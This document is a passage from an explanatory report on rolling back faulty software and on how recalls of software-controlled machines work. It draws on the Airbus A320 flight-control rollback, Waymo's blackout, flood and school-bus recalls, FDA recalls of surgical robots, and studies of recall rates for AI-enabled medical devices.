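Rollback, returning machines to an earlier version, is attractive because the old software has already worked in the field. Four things can spoil it.

The first is data that the new version has changed. For example, if the new version saved a gripper correction in tenths of a millimetre and the old version reads it in whole millimetres, a 3 mm correction becomes 30 mm. The maker can avoid this by storing a separate copy of the calibration for each version, though the old copy will be wrong if a technician has since replaced the wrist or moved a camera.

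Rollback can also reopen a security hole. Uptane's checks guard against an attacker who offers a machine old, genuine software with a known weakness. They can also block the maker's own rollback, so the maker may have to re-sign the old software as a new release, ideally with the hole fixed.

Reversing an update can also bring back the old version's defects. On a Universal Robots arm, going back from version 5.22 to 5.21.2 would have removed the emergency-stop error, but going back to 5.21.0 would have restored the harsh stops.

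An old learned policy may have little evidence behind it, because the fleet used it for only four weeks, and the robots' surroundings may have changed since.

Before each release, a maker should test the rollback on robots that have run the new version and saved data with it.

### The Airbus A320 action

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet. It lost only about 100 feet, but 22 of the 124 people aboard suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent copy of the US investigators' records.

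Airbus traced a possible cause to version L104 of the software in the ELAC, a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons. It concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data. The European aviation regulator, EASA (2026), says a software update introduced the weakness. Earlier versions, which ran on the same type of computer, did not have it.

The exact mechanism remains uncertain. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a chip from 0 to 1, and aircraft normally tolerate this because several channels check one another. Daniels (2026) suspects in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that L104 added functions without enough cross-checking, but he calls this a guess. The US investigation was still open when he wrote.

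On 28 November, Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) instructed airlines to return to the earlier software version, L103+, before each affected aircraft's next flight. In the worst case, the fault could have moved the elevators enough to overload the aircraft's structure. *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft might need the change.

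Mechanics could load L103+ directly onto some aircraft. Other aircraft had computers or wiring that did not allow this, so mechanics had to replace both computers with units already loaded with the old version. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated three hours of work for each of about 550 US aircraft. At that rate, a similar job on the example fleet would take 3,000 hours. A maker whose rollback may require replacing hardware has to keep enough spare parts and technicians.

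Staging would probably not have found this fault. If 6,000 aircraft each fly eight hours a day, they accumulate about 1.4 million hours a month, and a first stage of 100 aircraft would need almost five years to fly as many. For a fault this rare, a fast, well-rehearsed procedure for reversing the update matters more than a longer first stage.

Aircraft that returned to the old version, L103+, became safer in one respect but lost improvements that Airbus had made in L104 to reduce the risk of losing control in flight. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) explains that L104 limited how far a pilot could raise the nose after certain failures and kept other protections working when backup systems failed.

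Going back further would have revived a different problem. EASA's *AD 2020-0125* (2020) concerns a condition that could let the nose rise too far. Airlines had to restrict how they loaded the affected aircraft until L103 allowed wider limits. A rollback should therefore target a particular version that the maker has checked, which may not be the last or the oldest available.

In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) kept the ban on L104 but allowed later versions that Airbus approves for the aircraft. It also required airlines to amend flight manuals, since pilots need to know which protections their aircraft has. Warehouse staff would likewise need to be told if a rollback removed a robot's ability to recognise hands.

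Although the ELAC does not contain a learned policy, robot makers could use the same method to reverse software quickly across a fleet. However, they usually lack two things that helped Airbus: an old version with a long service record, and regulators who could keep every unmodified aircraft from carrying passengers.

### When one fault stops many machines

A common-cause failure disables many machines through something they share, such as a software version, a map or a network service. If each of 25 robots in a warehouse independently has a 1% chance of being out of service on a given day, the chance of losing all 25 at once is 1 in 10<sup>50</sup>. If they all also need a server that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing that day, the chance of losing all 25 is at least 1 in 1,000. Adding more robots that need the same server does not reduce that risk.

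A safety precaution can become a weakness shared across a fleet, as it did with Waymo's driverless taxis. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out the traffic lights across a third of San Francisco, as Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reports that the taxis stopped mid-ride and blocked traffic.

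Waymo's cars had a rule to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. Smart Cities Dive explains that a car could also request a confirmation check before it crossed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, and that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers on streets that were already congested. Waymo paused the service in the area, told the cars to pull over, and then returned them to depots in waves.

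The same thing could happen to the example fleet. If all 1,000 robots ask for help within a few minutes, 20 operators who spend two minutes on each request need 100 minutes to answer them all. The same operators might have kept up for years when only a few requests came in at a time. Waymo designed its system during its early deployment, when it had far fewer cars, and the system worked in smaller outages.

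Waymo responded with a fleet-wide update that gives the cars information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests for confirmation, but it also means that the cars make more of these crossings without it. Because all the cars share the update, a mistake in it could affect many junctions at once.

Stopping may be safe for one robot but hazardous when many stop at once. One stalled driverless taxi is a nuisance, but dozens can block a fire engine. Robots in a closed warehouse have more room to stop safely, though 25 waiting in the aisles could still obstruct an evacuation. This comparison is an inference, and the risk depends on the building.

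The safety researchers Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings want operators to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size, to show they can handle large-scale failures. LexisNexis (2025) put Waymo's fleet at more than 2,500 cars and reported Koopman's warning that an earthquake would have been a problem. The proposal makes sense because the number of simultaneous requests grows with the fleet, so a test with a few cars cannot reveal the backlog a large fleet would face.

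A robot maker can test for this without waiting for a blackout. It can disconnect one warehouse from the network on a quiet night and count how many robots reach a safe place without help. It can also send its operators 1,000 simulated requests at once and measure how long they take to answer the last one.

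## How recalls of software-controlled machines work

A recall often installs the same software that a maker could have sent out as an ordinary update, but it does so through a legal process. Someone decides that the product has a safety defect, a public record identifies the affected machines, owners get the correction free, and a regulator can question whether the maker has done enough. US law sets out this process in most detail for vehicles and medical devices, and most general-purpose robots fall outside both sets of rules.

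### Vehicle recalls, from decision to final report

A vehicle recall begins when the maker or NHTSA decides that a defect affects safety. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a maker that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it is safety-related must notify NHTSA and the owners. If the maker disagrees, NHTSA can make an initial decision itself, disclose the information behind it, hear objections from the maker and other interested parties, and then order a recall. Cases rarely get that far, because most makers agree to a recall once investigators press them. A maker must still report any defect it has decided is safety-related, even though news stories often call these recalls voluntary.

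The maker then has five working days to send NHTSA a report, usually called a Part 573 report after the regulation that requires it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) requires the first version to at least name the maker, describe the defect and its risk, and identify the affected vehicles, including how they differ from similar ones not being recalled. The maker can add other details once it has confirmed them, such as the number of vehicles, the remedy, and a dated history of the events that led to the decision. If the maker later finds it listed the wrong vehicles, it has another five working days to correct the report.

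The five days start with the decision, not the first accident, so a maker can gain time by investigating slowly. But NHTSA has fined carmakers that should have decided sooner.

A software defect usually affects every machine that runs the faulty version, regardless of when it was built, whereas a bad batch of bolts affects only vehicles built in certain weeks, and perhaps only a few of those. The maker therefore needs an accurate record of which version each machine runs. With a learned policy, the fault may have entered through training data several versions ago and survived each retraining since. To find out where the fault began, the maker of the example fleet would have to keep its old versions and run them all on the scene where the policy failed.

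Next, the maker writes to the owners. The letter must describe the defect and the risk, explain how and when to get the free remedy, and tell owners how to complain to the government if they don't get it.

For a vehicle, the remedy can be a repair, an equivalent replacement, or a refund of the price minus depreciation, as U.S. Code sets out in its section on remedies. The maker chooses which. If it chooses a repair and has not done it adequately within 60 days of the owner bringing the vehicle in, the law presumes that it has taken too long unless it can show otherwise, and it then owes a replacement or a refund. (The right to a free remedy ends for vehicles first sold more than 15 years before the notice.)

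The maker reports its progress to NHTSA for eight quarters and then once a year for three years. NHTSA publishes the share of vehicles that have received the remedy. It can also hold a hearing on whether the maker has met its duties, and order it to do more. The example fleet would go through 65 policy versions during the five years of reporting, so a robot maker would have to count the robots running the corrected version or any later version that keeps the correction.

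### An interim restriction on 3,791 driverless taxis

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove in anyway. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the water swept the car into a creek.

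Waymo had no corrected software to send out, but it restricted its whole fleet the same day.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 April | The car enters the flood. Waymo restricts all 3,791 cars. |
| 24 April | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall. |
| 1 May | Waymo reports to NHTSA, by the date in NHTSA's letter. The published copy of the report carries the date 6 May. |
| 11 May | NHTSA acknowledges the recall and requires an amended report. |
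| 20 May | Another empty Waymo car gets stuck on a flooded road, in Atlanta. |
| 21 May | Waymo announces that it has halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio has been closed since late April. |

An interim restriction is a temporary limit on where or how machines operate until a remedy is ready. Waymo's combined weather-related controls on operation with changes to the maps its cars use, to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The filing describes no change to what a car does once it detects floodwater.

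Only the limits were in place when Electrek's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis over flooded road incident, deploying OTA software fix* (2026) described the recall as a software fix. In its letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA treated the limits as an interim measure, noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a remedy, and required an amended report describing one.

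The limits failed in Atlanta a month later, when the car entered the water before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood alert. Waymo uses these alerts to plan its operations, and its restriction depended on them, so it did not keep the car out. Waymo did not answer when a newspaper asked how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main, according to AJC (2026).

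AJC also reports a passenger's account of a ride on which the taxi met water three times. It got stuck in a flooded church car park while trying to pull over for safety, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and then it got stuck again under a bridge. The restriction covered faster roads, not car parks. If the car did not slow down for the second flood, it may not have recognised the water, which would be a different fault from the one in the recall report. This is one passenger's recollection, which Waymo could check against its logs.

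Halting service in whole cities was a cruder but more reliable limit, because nobody had to predict where the water would be. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told TTNews that a pause was the responsible choice in the short term, but a taxi service can't shut down whenever the weather is bad. Waymo has used the same approach on freeways. It stopped freeway trips in May, resumed them on 25 June with the new software described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and stopped again in November, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

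A robot maker choosing an interim restriction should check what the restriction depends on. If the example robots' policy misjudges hands between shelves, the maker could keep the robots out of aisles where the shift plan puts people. This would fail whenever somebody entered an aisle that the plan showed as empty, much as the weather limits failed when rain came before the alert. The scanner-based speed limit described earlier would lose more working time, but it would not depend on the plan being right.

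### When customers own the machines

Waymo could restrict every car within a day because it owns them all. It knew what software each one ran, needed nobody's consent, and had no outside owners or dealers to notify. It applied the restriction four days before it formally decided to hold a recall. By contrast, FCA US took almost six weeks after its faulty update to mail interim letters to Jeep owners.

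Suppose instead that the example robots belong to 40 companies with 25 robots each. The maker finds a fault that occurs once in 100,000 hours and sends out a restriction that halves the arm's speed. Two customers decline to install it, one because it has orders to ship before a holiday and the other because its robots have no outside connection. Their 50 robots run a total of 100,000 hours a year, so the fault will still occur among them about once a year.

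The maker can prevent some of this in the sales contract, by reserving the right to impose safety limits remotely and settling who pays for the lost work. It also needs to know who has the robots, which becomes harder after a few resales. A maker that leases its robots keeps more of Waymo's advantages.

US law lets private owners keep driving a car that has an open recall, but it holds rental companies to a stricter rule. A rental company must stop renting out an affected car as soon as practicable, and within 24 hours of receiving the notice (48 hours if the notice covers more than 5,000 of its vehicles). If no remedy exists yet, but the notice specifies a temporary alteration that eliminates the risk, the company may make the alteration and rent the car out until the remedy arrives. Waymo's weather limits, which this rule does not cover, would probably not have qualified, because they reduced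 the risk without eliminating it. A similar rule would suit leased robots well.

A drawback of central ownership is that NHTSA depends more on the company's own account. After the faulty Jeep update, NHTSA received more than 200 complaints from owners within four days. When one company owns every machine, there are no independent owners to complain, so outside evidence has to come from passengers, bystanders and the police, who cannot see the software version or the logs.

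It is also debatable whether the law's reporting rules cover such fleets. The rules apply to vehicles and equipment that have left the maker's "direct control", but Waymo owns, maintains and dispatches its taxis. Waymo files reports anyway. A recall law for robots should explicitly cover fleets that makers run themselves.

### How the FDA handles a faulty device

The FDA divides device recalls into corrections and removals. eCFR's *General Provisions* defines a correction as a repair, adjustment, relabelling or inspection done without moving the device elsewhere, and a removal as one done after moving it. A software update installed in a hospital is a correction. Companies start most device recalls themselves, though the FDA can order one when serious harm is likely.

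A company that starts correcting or removing a device to reduce a risk to health has 10 working days to report it, according to eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals*. Those days count from the start of the correction or removal, whereas a carmaker's five days count from its decision that a defect is safety-related. The report covers what happened, any injuries, the number of devices and who received them, and includes copies of the company's messages to customers. It does not count as an admission that the device hurt anybody, so companies have one less reason to avoid reporting.

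A company can improve a device's performance without reporting the change, unless it reduces a risk to health or remedies a violation of the law. Routine servicing is also exempt, but identical repairs to many units do not count as routine. Otherwise, a company could replace the same weak joint in every robot it had sold and classify the work as routine servicing.

The FDA then evaluates how serious the hazard is and how likely, and assigns a class. The definitions, as Johner Institute, a consultancy, gives them, are:

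- Class I: there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause death or serious harm to health.
- Class II: the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote.
- Class III: the product is not likely to cause harm.

The company also writes a recall strategy, which includes effectiveness checks, where someone contacts customers to confirm that they received the notice and acted on it. FindLaw's *Recall strategy* lists five levels of checks. Level A covers every customer, B a share between 10% and 100%, C 10%, D 2%, and E none. The percentages suit products with thousands of customers. In the example fleet of 40 warehouses, 10% would be four sites and 2% would be less than one, so only level A makes sense.

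While the recall is open, the company sends the FDA status reports, generally every two to four weeks, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. RAPS says these reports are required, but under the rule, eCFR's *Recall status reports*, the FDA only requests them. When the company believes it has finished, it can ask the FDA in writing to terminate the recall. Until the FDA agrees, the public database lists the recall as open.

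### Two recalls of surgical robots

MONARCH is a robotic system that steers a thin, flexible camera tube into a patient's lungs. During setup, staff select the patient's left or right side. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall MONARCH Platform, Bronchoscopy* (2026) reports that if the application restarted after staff chose a side but before they loaded the camera tube, it came back with the left side selected. If staff had chosen the right, the robot's arms could move unexpectedly towards the left and touch the patient or the breathing tube.

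The maker, Auris Health, emailed customers a workaround on 21 January 2026 because no corrected software was ready. If the application restarts during setup, the company said, staff should clear the fault message and then restart the whole system, which requires them to select the side and align the robot again. The company said it would contact customers to schedule an update once it had one. The recall covers 173 systems in the United States, Canada, China and Hong Kong, and the FDA put it in Class II.

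Waymo could change the behaviour of its whole fleet centrally, but someone has to carry out the MONARCH workaround in the treatment room each time, and must remember an email in the middle of a procedure that has just gone wrong. Auris also asked customers to return a form acknowledging the notice and to forward the notice to any new owner of a system. A returned form is evidence that somebody read the email, but not that the nurse on duty six weeks later knows about it.

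MONARCH's fault was an ordinary fault in conventional software, and the lesson applies directly to general-purpose robots because any robot can restart halfway through a job. A robot that loses a safety-relevant setting should request it again and stay still until it receives it.

The second case concerns Versius, a surgical robot from the British company CMR Surgical. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Versius Surgical System US* (2026) covers two surgeon's consoles, both in California. The factory had forgotten to switch on secure boot, which checks that the software a computer loads at start-up has a valid signature. Without it, a console could start up with tampered software, even if the company signed every update properly. CMR Surgical began notifying customers on 16 June 2026, and the company or its local distributor was to configure the consoles.

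The record lists both consoles by serial number, which is possible only because the company tracked each unit. The case also shows that Class II is broad enough to include both a missing security setting that might never matter and an arm that could push against a patient's breathing tube.

### Who would handle a household or factory robot

The agency depends on what the robot is for, not how it works.

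| Machine in the United States | Body responsible | What it can do about a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | NHTSA | Order a recall after hearing the maker |
| Surgical or other medical robot | FDA | Classify and oversee recalls, and order one in serious cases |
| Household robot | Consumer Product Safety Commission | Negotiate a recall, or order a repair, replacement or refund after a hearing |
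| Factory or warehouse robot | No federal recall agency | OSHA can require the employer to protect workers, but it cannot order the maker to recall a product |

The same model of humanoid could therefore come under different rules in a kitchen and in a warehouse. If its policy sometimes made it swing an arm at head height, the Consumer Product Safety Commission could require the maker to correct the robots it had sold to families. Whether the maker corrected identical robots in warehouses would depend on its goodwill, its contracts and its fear of lawsuits.

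Universal Robots' voluntary notice about harsh stops had most of the features of a recall, including a list of affected versions and free repairs. But no US agency had the power to ask whether the list was complete or whether the new software detected a failing joint.

European law is more consistent because the Machinery Regulation's duty to correct, withdraw or recall machines also covers warehouse robots, and national authorities can enforce it. In the United States, a buyer of the example fleet could copy the main duties into the purchase contract, including a deadline for reporting defects, a list of affected robots, a free remedy and regular completion figures. An insurer could take on some of the regulator's role by asking for the evidence before renewing a policy.

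### How often AI-enabled medical devices have recalls

No agency publishes recall rates for robots with learned policies. The closest figures come from two studies of AI-enabled medical devices, most of which analyse images or signals and do not move.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). They counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as one event, so a recall that covered three devices counted three times. Sixty devices (6.3%) had at least one recall, with 182 events in total. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these events, and physical hazards caused only 14.

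Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within 12 months of the FDA's clearance, about double the share that earlier research found for all devices cleared by the same route. Only 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, and another 4.8% had their first recall during the next four years, or about 1.2% a year. The risk was therefore nearly three times as high in the first year as in an average year of the next four. These percentages of devices allow for some having been on sale for only a short time.

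Devices whose public FDA summaries reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too quickly. It's also possible that large companies find more faults because they sell more units and have better systems for collecting complaints. The study used existing records from one point in time, so it can't separate these explanations. It also relied on what companies had published about validation, and had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022.

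By the end of the study, 108 events were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. "Unresolved" is an administrative status, so some of the affected customers may have had a working remedy for a long time.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) followed 903 devices from authorisation until a recall or the end of August 2024. Of these, 43 (4.8%) were recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. The lower count may partly reflect the earlier cut-off and a different way of matching records.

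Their results are hazard ratios, which compare how quickly recalls occur in two groups. A ratio of 2 means that, at any given moment, devices in one group are twice as likely to be recalled as those in the other. Each ratio has a 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

| Compared with other devices | Hazard ratio | 95% credible interval |
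|---|---|---|
| No information on clinical studies | 1.39 | 0.84 to 3.52 |
| Flagged by a tool that collects safety reports | 4.28 | 1.01 to 13.10 |
| Flagged by that tool and in the FDA's database of adverse events | 2.77 | 0.87 to 14.28 |
| Problems with incorrect use | 3.33 | 0.97 to 10.71 |
| Problems with temperature | 0.45 | 0.03 to 1.26 |
| Problems with labelling | 0.55 | 0.06 to 1.37 |

Only one of the six intervals excludes 1, which would mean no difference, and only barely. Ren and colleagues conclude that missing information on clinical studies is associated with a higher chance of recall, but their interval also allows for a slightly lower chance. The direction of their result agrees with Lee and colleagues' stronger result, but it adds less support than an independent sample would because the two studies cover many of the same devices and recalls. The link with safety reports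 is partly circular, because reports of problems often lead a company to issue a recall.

Both studies measure how often companies recall devices, not how often devices fail. A company that never investigated complaints would have few recalls even if its devices often failed. For robots, the studies support little more than the inference that serious faults tend to emerge soon after release, and that testing under real conditions beforehand probably prevents some of them.

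### Whether a remote update should count as a recall

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote in February 2023 that the word "recall" was "anachronistic and just flat wrong" for an over-the-air update. To most people, a recall means taking the car back to a dealer, but a driver whose car updated itself overnight may get a recall letter weeks later that requires no action. If most recall letters are like that, people may start ignoring the ones with instructions to stop driving.

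Critics also object that the word "recall" hurts a company's reputation. Newspapers use recall totals as a measure of quality, so a maker that finds and corrects many small faults can look worse than one that leaves them alone. In these totals, the Versius recall of two consoles counts the same as Tesla's December 2023 recall of about two million cars over its Autopilot driver-assistance system. A company that expects bad headlines has a reason to delay a correction or describe it as an improvement.

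NHTSA holds that a safety defect requires a recall however it is repaired. In October 2021, after Tesla changed how Autopilot detected emergency vehicles and did not file a recall, the agency wrote to the company that a maker must file one whenever an over-the-air update corrects a safety defect. The strongest reason for this rule is that a filing creates a public record. When Waymo filed its school bus recall in December 2025, every affected car already had the new software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The filing still gave the public a dated description of the fault and a claim that outsiders could check. A recall is also the only way for some owners to learn that their machine missed an update or was previously dangerous.

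Companies also distort research when they correct faults through software updates without labelling them as recalls. Lee and colleagues had to leave out such updates, so if more companies corrected faults this way, AI-enabled devices would appear safer even if they were no safer.

The critics make a good case against the word "recall", but their case against the process is weak. The legal duties to notify owners and provide a remedy follow from the defect, whatever the label, so a regulator could keep all of them and use clearer headings on notices, such as "safety defect, already corrected remotely" or "safety defect, visit needed". The FDA partly does this already by distinguishing corrections from removals, although its public database still lists both as recalls.

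Learned policies make it harder to decide which updates count as recalls. Each new version of the example fleet's policy changes the robots' behaviour in thousands of situations, and some of those changes will keep the arm further from people. If the maker called every such update a recall, it would announce 13 a year and customers would soon stop reading the notices, but if it called none of them recalls, it could correct a dangerous fault without telling anybody. One workable rule would be to announce a recall whenever an update corrects behaviour that had broken a claim in the safety case, such as the limit of one close approach per 1,000 hours, or that would have justified stopping the robots. An update that only makes the robots drop fewer boxes would not count, unless the boxes had been falling near people.

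## Checking whether a recall fixed the fault

A maker can install a remedy on every affected machine without correcting the dangerous behaviour. Recall completion figures measure only installations, so someone has to check separately whether the behaviour has stopped. NHTSA is doing this for Waymo's driverless taxis, which kept passing stopped school buses after a software fix, and it has raised similar doubts about Tesla's Autopilot. In both cases, a count of incidents after the update is not enough to show whether the fix worked.

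### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. Waymo's cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. According to the recall report Waymo filed with NHTSA, this feature did not conflict with the law until the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The new predictions sometimes led the software to conclude that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and the car then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

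This was a regression, and it would have been hard to find by testing the new predictions alone. They may well have been more accurate on average, and the feature for priority vehicles had not changed. The filing does not describe the predictor, but in driverless cars it is usually a learned network. I infer from this case that a general-purpose robot could develop the same kind of fault whenever a retrained component feeds a rule that engineers wrote for its predecessor.

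| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet receives the August release. |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on. Field monitoring records the event, which Waymo later identifies as the first known case. |
| October | Engineers investigating a rise in such events find the cause. |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule. |
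| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix in stages. |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall. |
| 10 December | Waymo files recall 25E084, which covers 3,067 cars. |

The committee made its decision 38 days after the first known event, and the hotfix reached the last car 18 days later. With the hotfix, the cars no longer prioritize getting out of the way over staying still for a bus with active signals. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations dated between 25 September and 14 November, and knew of no collisions.

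The Austin school district counted more violations, and its lawyers listed 19 since the start of the school year in a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025). Five came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that software updates were in place. In one of those five, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

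Four days later, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo said it considered its recent fixes sufficient and would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The hotfix rollout began on 5 November and took 12 days, so some of the cars in the five later violations may still have been running the old software. The violations therefore don't prove that the hotfix failed. Finding out which software those cars were running would require a record of the version in each car at the time of its violation.

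At least seven of Austin's 19 violations were not among Waymo's 12 citations. Waymo counted only citations it had traced to one fault, whereas the district counted every car that passed a bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) likewise covers passing a school bus at any stage of loading or unloading, whatever the reason. A remedy could therefore fully correct the recalled defect while cars continued to pass school buses for other reasons.

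### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

One such case occurred eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the hotfix. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus loading students at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

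The hotfix may have worked as intended here, since the car stopped and moved off only after a person gave it a wrong answer. The recall report describes no change to remote assistance. The NTSB is still investigating this case and similar ones in Austin, including one involving a bus on a special-needs route two days later, and has not determined a probable cause.

A wrong "Yes" only delays the car by a minute or so, but a wrong "No" sends it past children boarding a bus. Suppose a fleet sends 500 such questions a day and assistants wrongly answer "No" to 1% of them. Five cars a day would then pass a bus illegally, however good the driving software was. Requiring a second assistant to agree before the car moves would reduce this to one car every 20 days if the two made mistakes independently. Their mistakes probably would not be independent, because both would be looking at the same camera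 image.

Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop. Waymo's Safety Board had reviewed how often human drivers do this before it decided on the recall. Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers helps show how dangerous the cars are overall, but to judge the remedy, investigators have to compare the cars before and after the hotfix.

### What "a majority after the fix" shows

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier remedy was adequate. The query, RQ26006, covers 2,895 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety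 Violations* (2026), NHTSA will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents. The query could lead to a new or wider recall, but opening it is not a finding that the fix failed.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

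Most of a fleet's recorded incidents can come after a fix that worked well, because the period after the fix is longer. Suppose a fleet has 20 incidents in the two months before a fix and 25 in the twelve months after it. Then 56% of the incidents happened after the fix, but the monthly rate fell from 10 to about 2.

The real periods are about as uneven. The rollout ended 56 days after the first known event, and the query opened 354 days later. If NHTSA's count covers exactly those two periods and the fix did nothing, about 86% of the incidents would have come after the rollout. Under the same assumption about the count, a bare majority of 51% would mean the daily rate fell by about 84%. NHTSA's statement is compatible with either, and the total that would distinguish them is confidential. The public summary lists only eight citations from Austin, according to Bot Mutiny.

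The statement does show that the cars kept passing school buses after they all had the remedy. That is enough to justify an investigation, because the law requires drivers to stop every time.

Waymo's reply deserves some weight. The 12 citations in its recall report came in just over seven weeks, about 1.6 a week. Roughly 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and the query, so at the old rate Waymo would have received about 30 citations. Receiving none would be strong evidence of an improvement, provided the school districts were still watching and issuing tickets as before. But some incidents don't lead to citations, including the first known one, on 22 September 2025.

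Investigators need four kinds of data to judge the fix properly:

- **Exposure.** Waymo's fleet has been growing. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) estimated the fleet at 2,000 cars in October 2025, and the recall two months later covered 3,067.
- **Encounters with stopped school buses.** Miles driven at midnight or in July give a car almost no opportunity to pass one.
- **The software version in each car at the time.** This separates cars that had the fix from cars still waiting for it.
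- **The cause of each incident.** A wrong answer from a remote assistant and a return of the old fault call for different remedies.

NHTSA asked Waymo for all of these in December 2025, including the number of stopped school buses each car had encountered. The table adds invented encounters and causes to the earlier example to show what can be learned from them.

| | Two months before the fix | Twelve months after |
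|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 20 | 25 |
| Encounters with stopped school buses | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| Incidents per 100,000 encounters | 50 | 6.3 |
| From the recalled fault, per 100,000 | 45 (18 incidents) | 0.3 (1 incident) |
| From other causes, per 100,000 | 5 (2 incidents) | 6 (24 incidents) |

In this example, the remedy almost eliminated the recalled fault, but incidents from other causes continued at about the same rate, so the maker would need a second remedy for them. If the recalled fault had caused all 25 later incidents, the totals would be the same, but the first remedy would need more work.

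A falling rate can also mislead, because makers tend to act after a bad month. Suppose each of the 40 warehouses in the example fleet averages two close approaches a month. In about half of all months, at least one warehouse will have six or more by chance alone. If the maker adjusts the robots there, the count will probably return to about two the next month even if the adjustment did nothing. This matters less when engineers have found a specific cause, as Waymo did.

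### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA reviewed 956 reported crashes and found 467 that fitted three patterns (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. The agency concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and Tesla filed recall 23V838 on 12 December 2023.

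The remedy consisted of five software changes, including larger alerts, stricter checks on the driver's attention and a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened query RQ24009 to find out whether the changes were adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the number of cars as 2,031,220 and reports 20 crashes after the remedy.

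NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, sorts those 20 crashes into the same three patterns. The percentages below are calculated from the counts.

| Type of crash | Before the recall | With the remedy installed |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| The driver switched off the steering by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
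| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |

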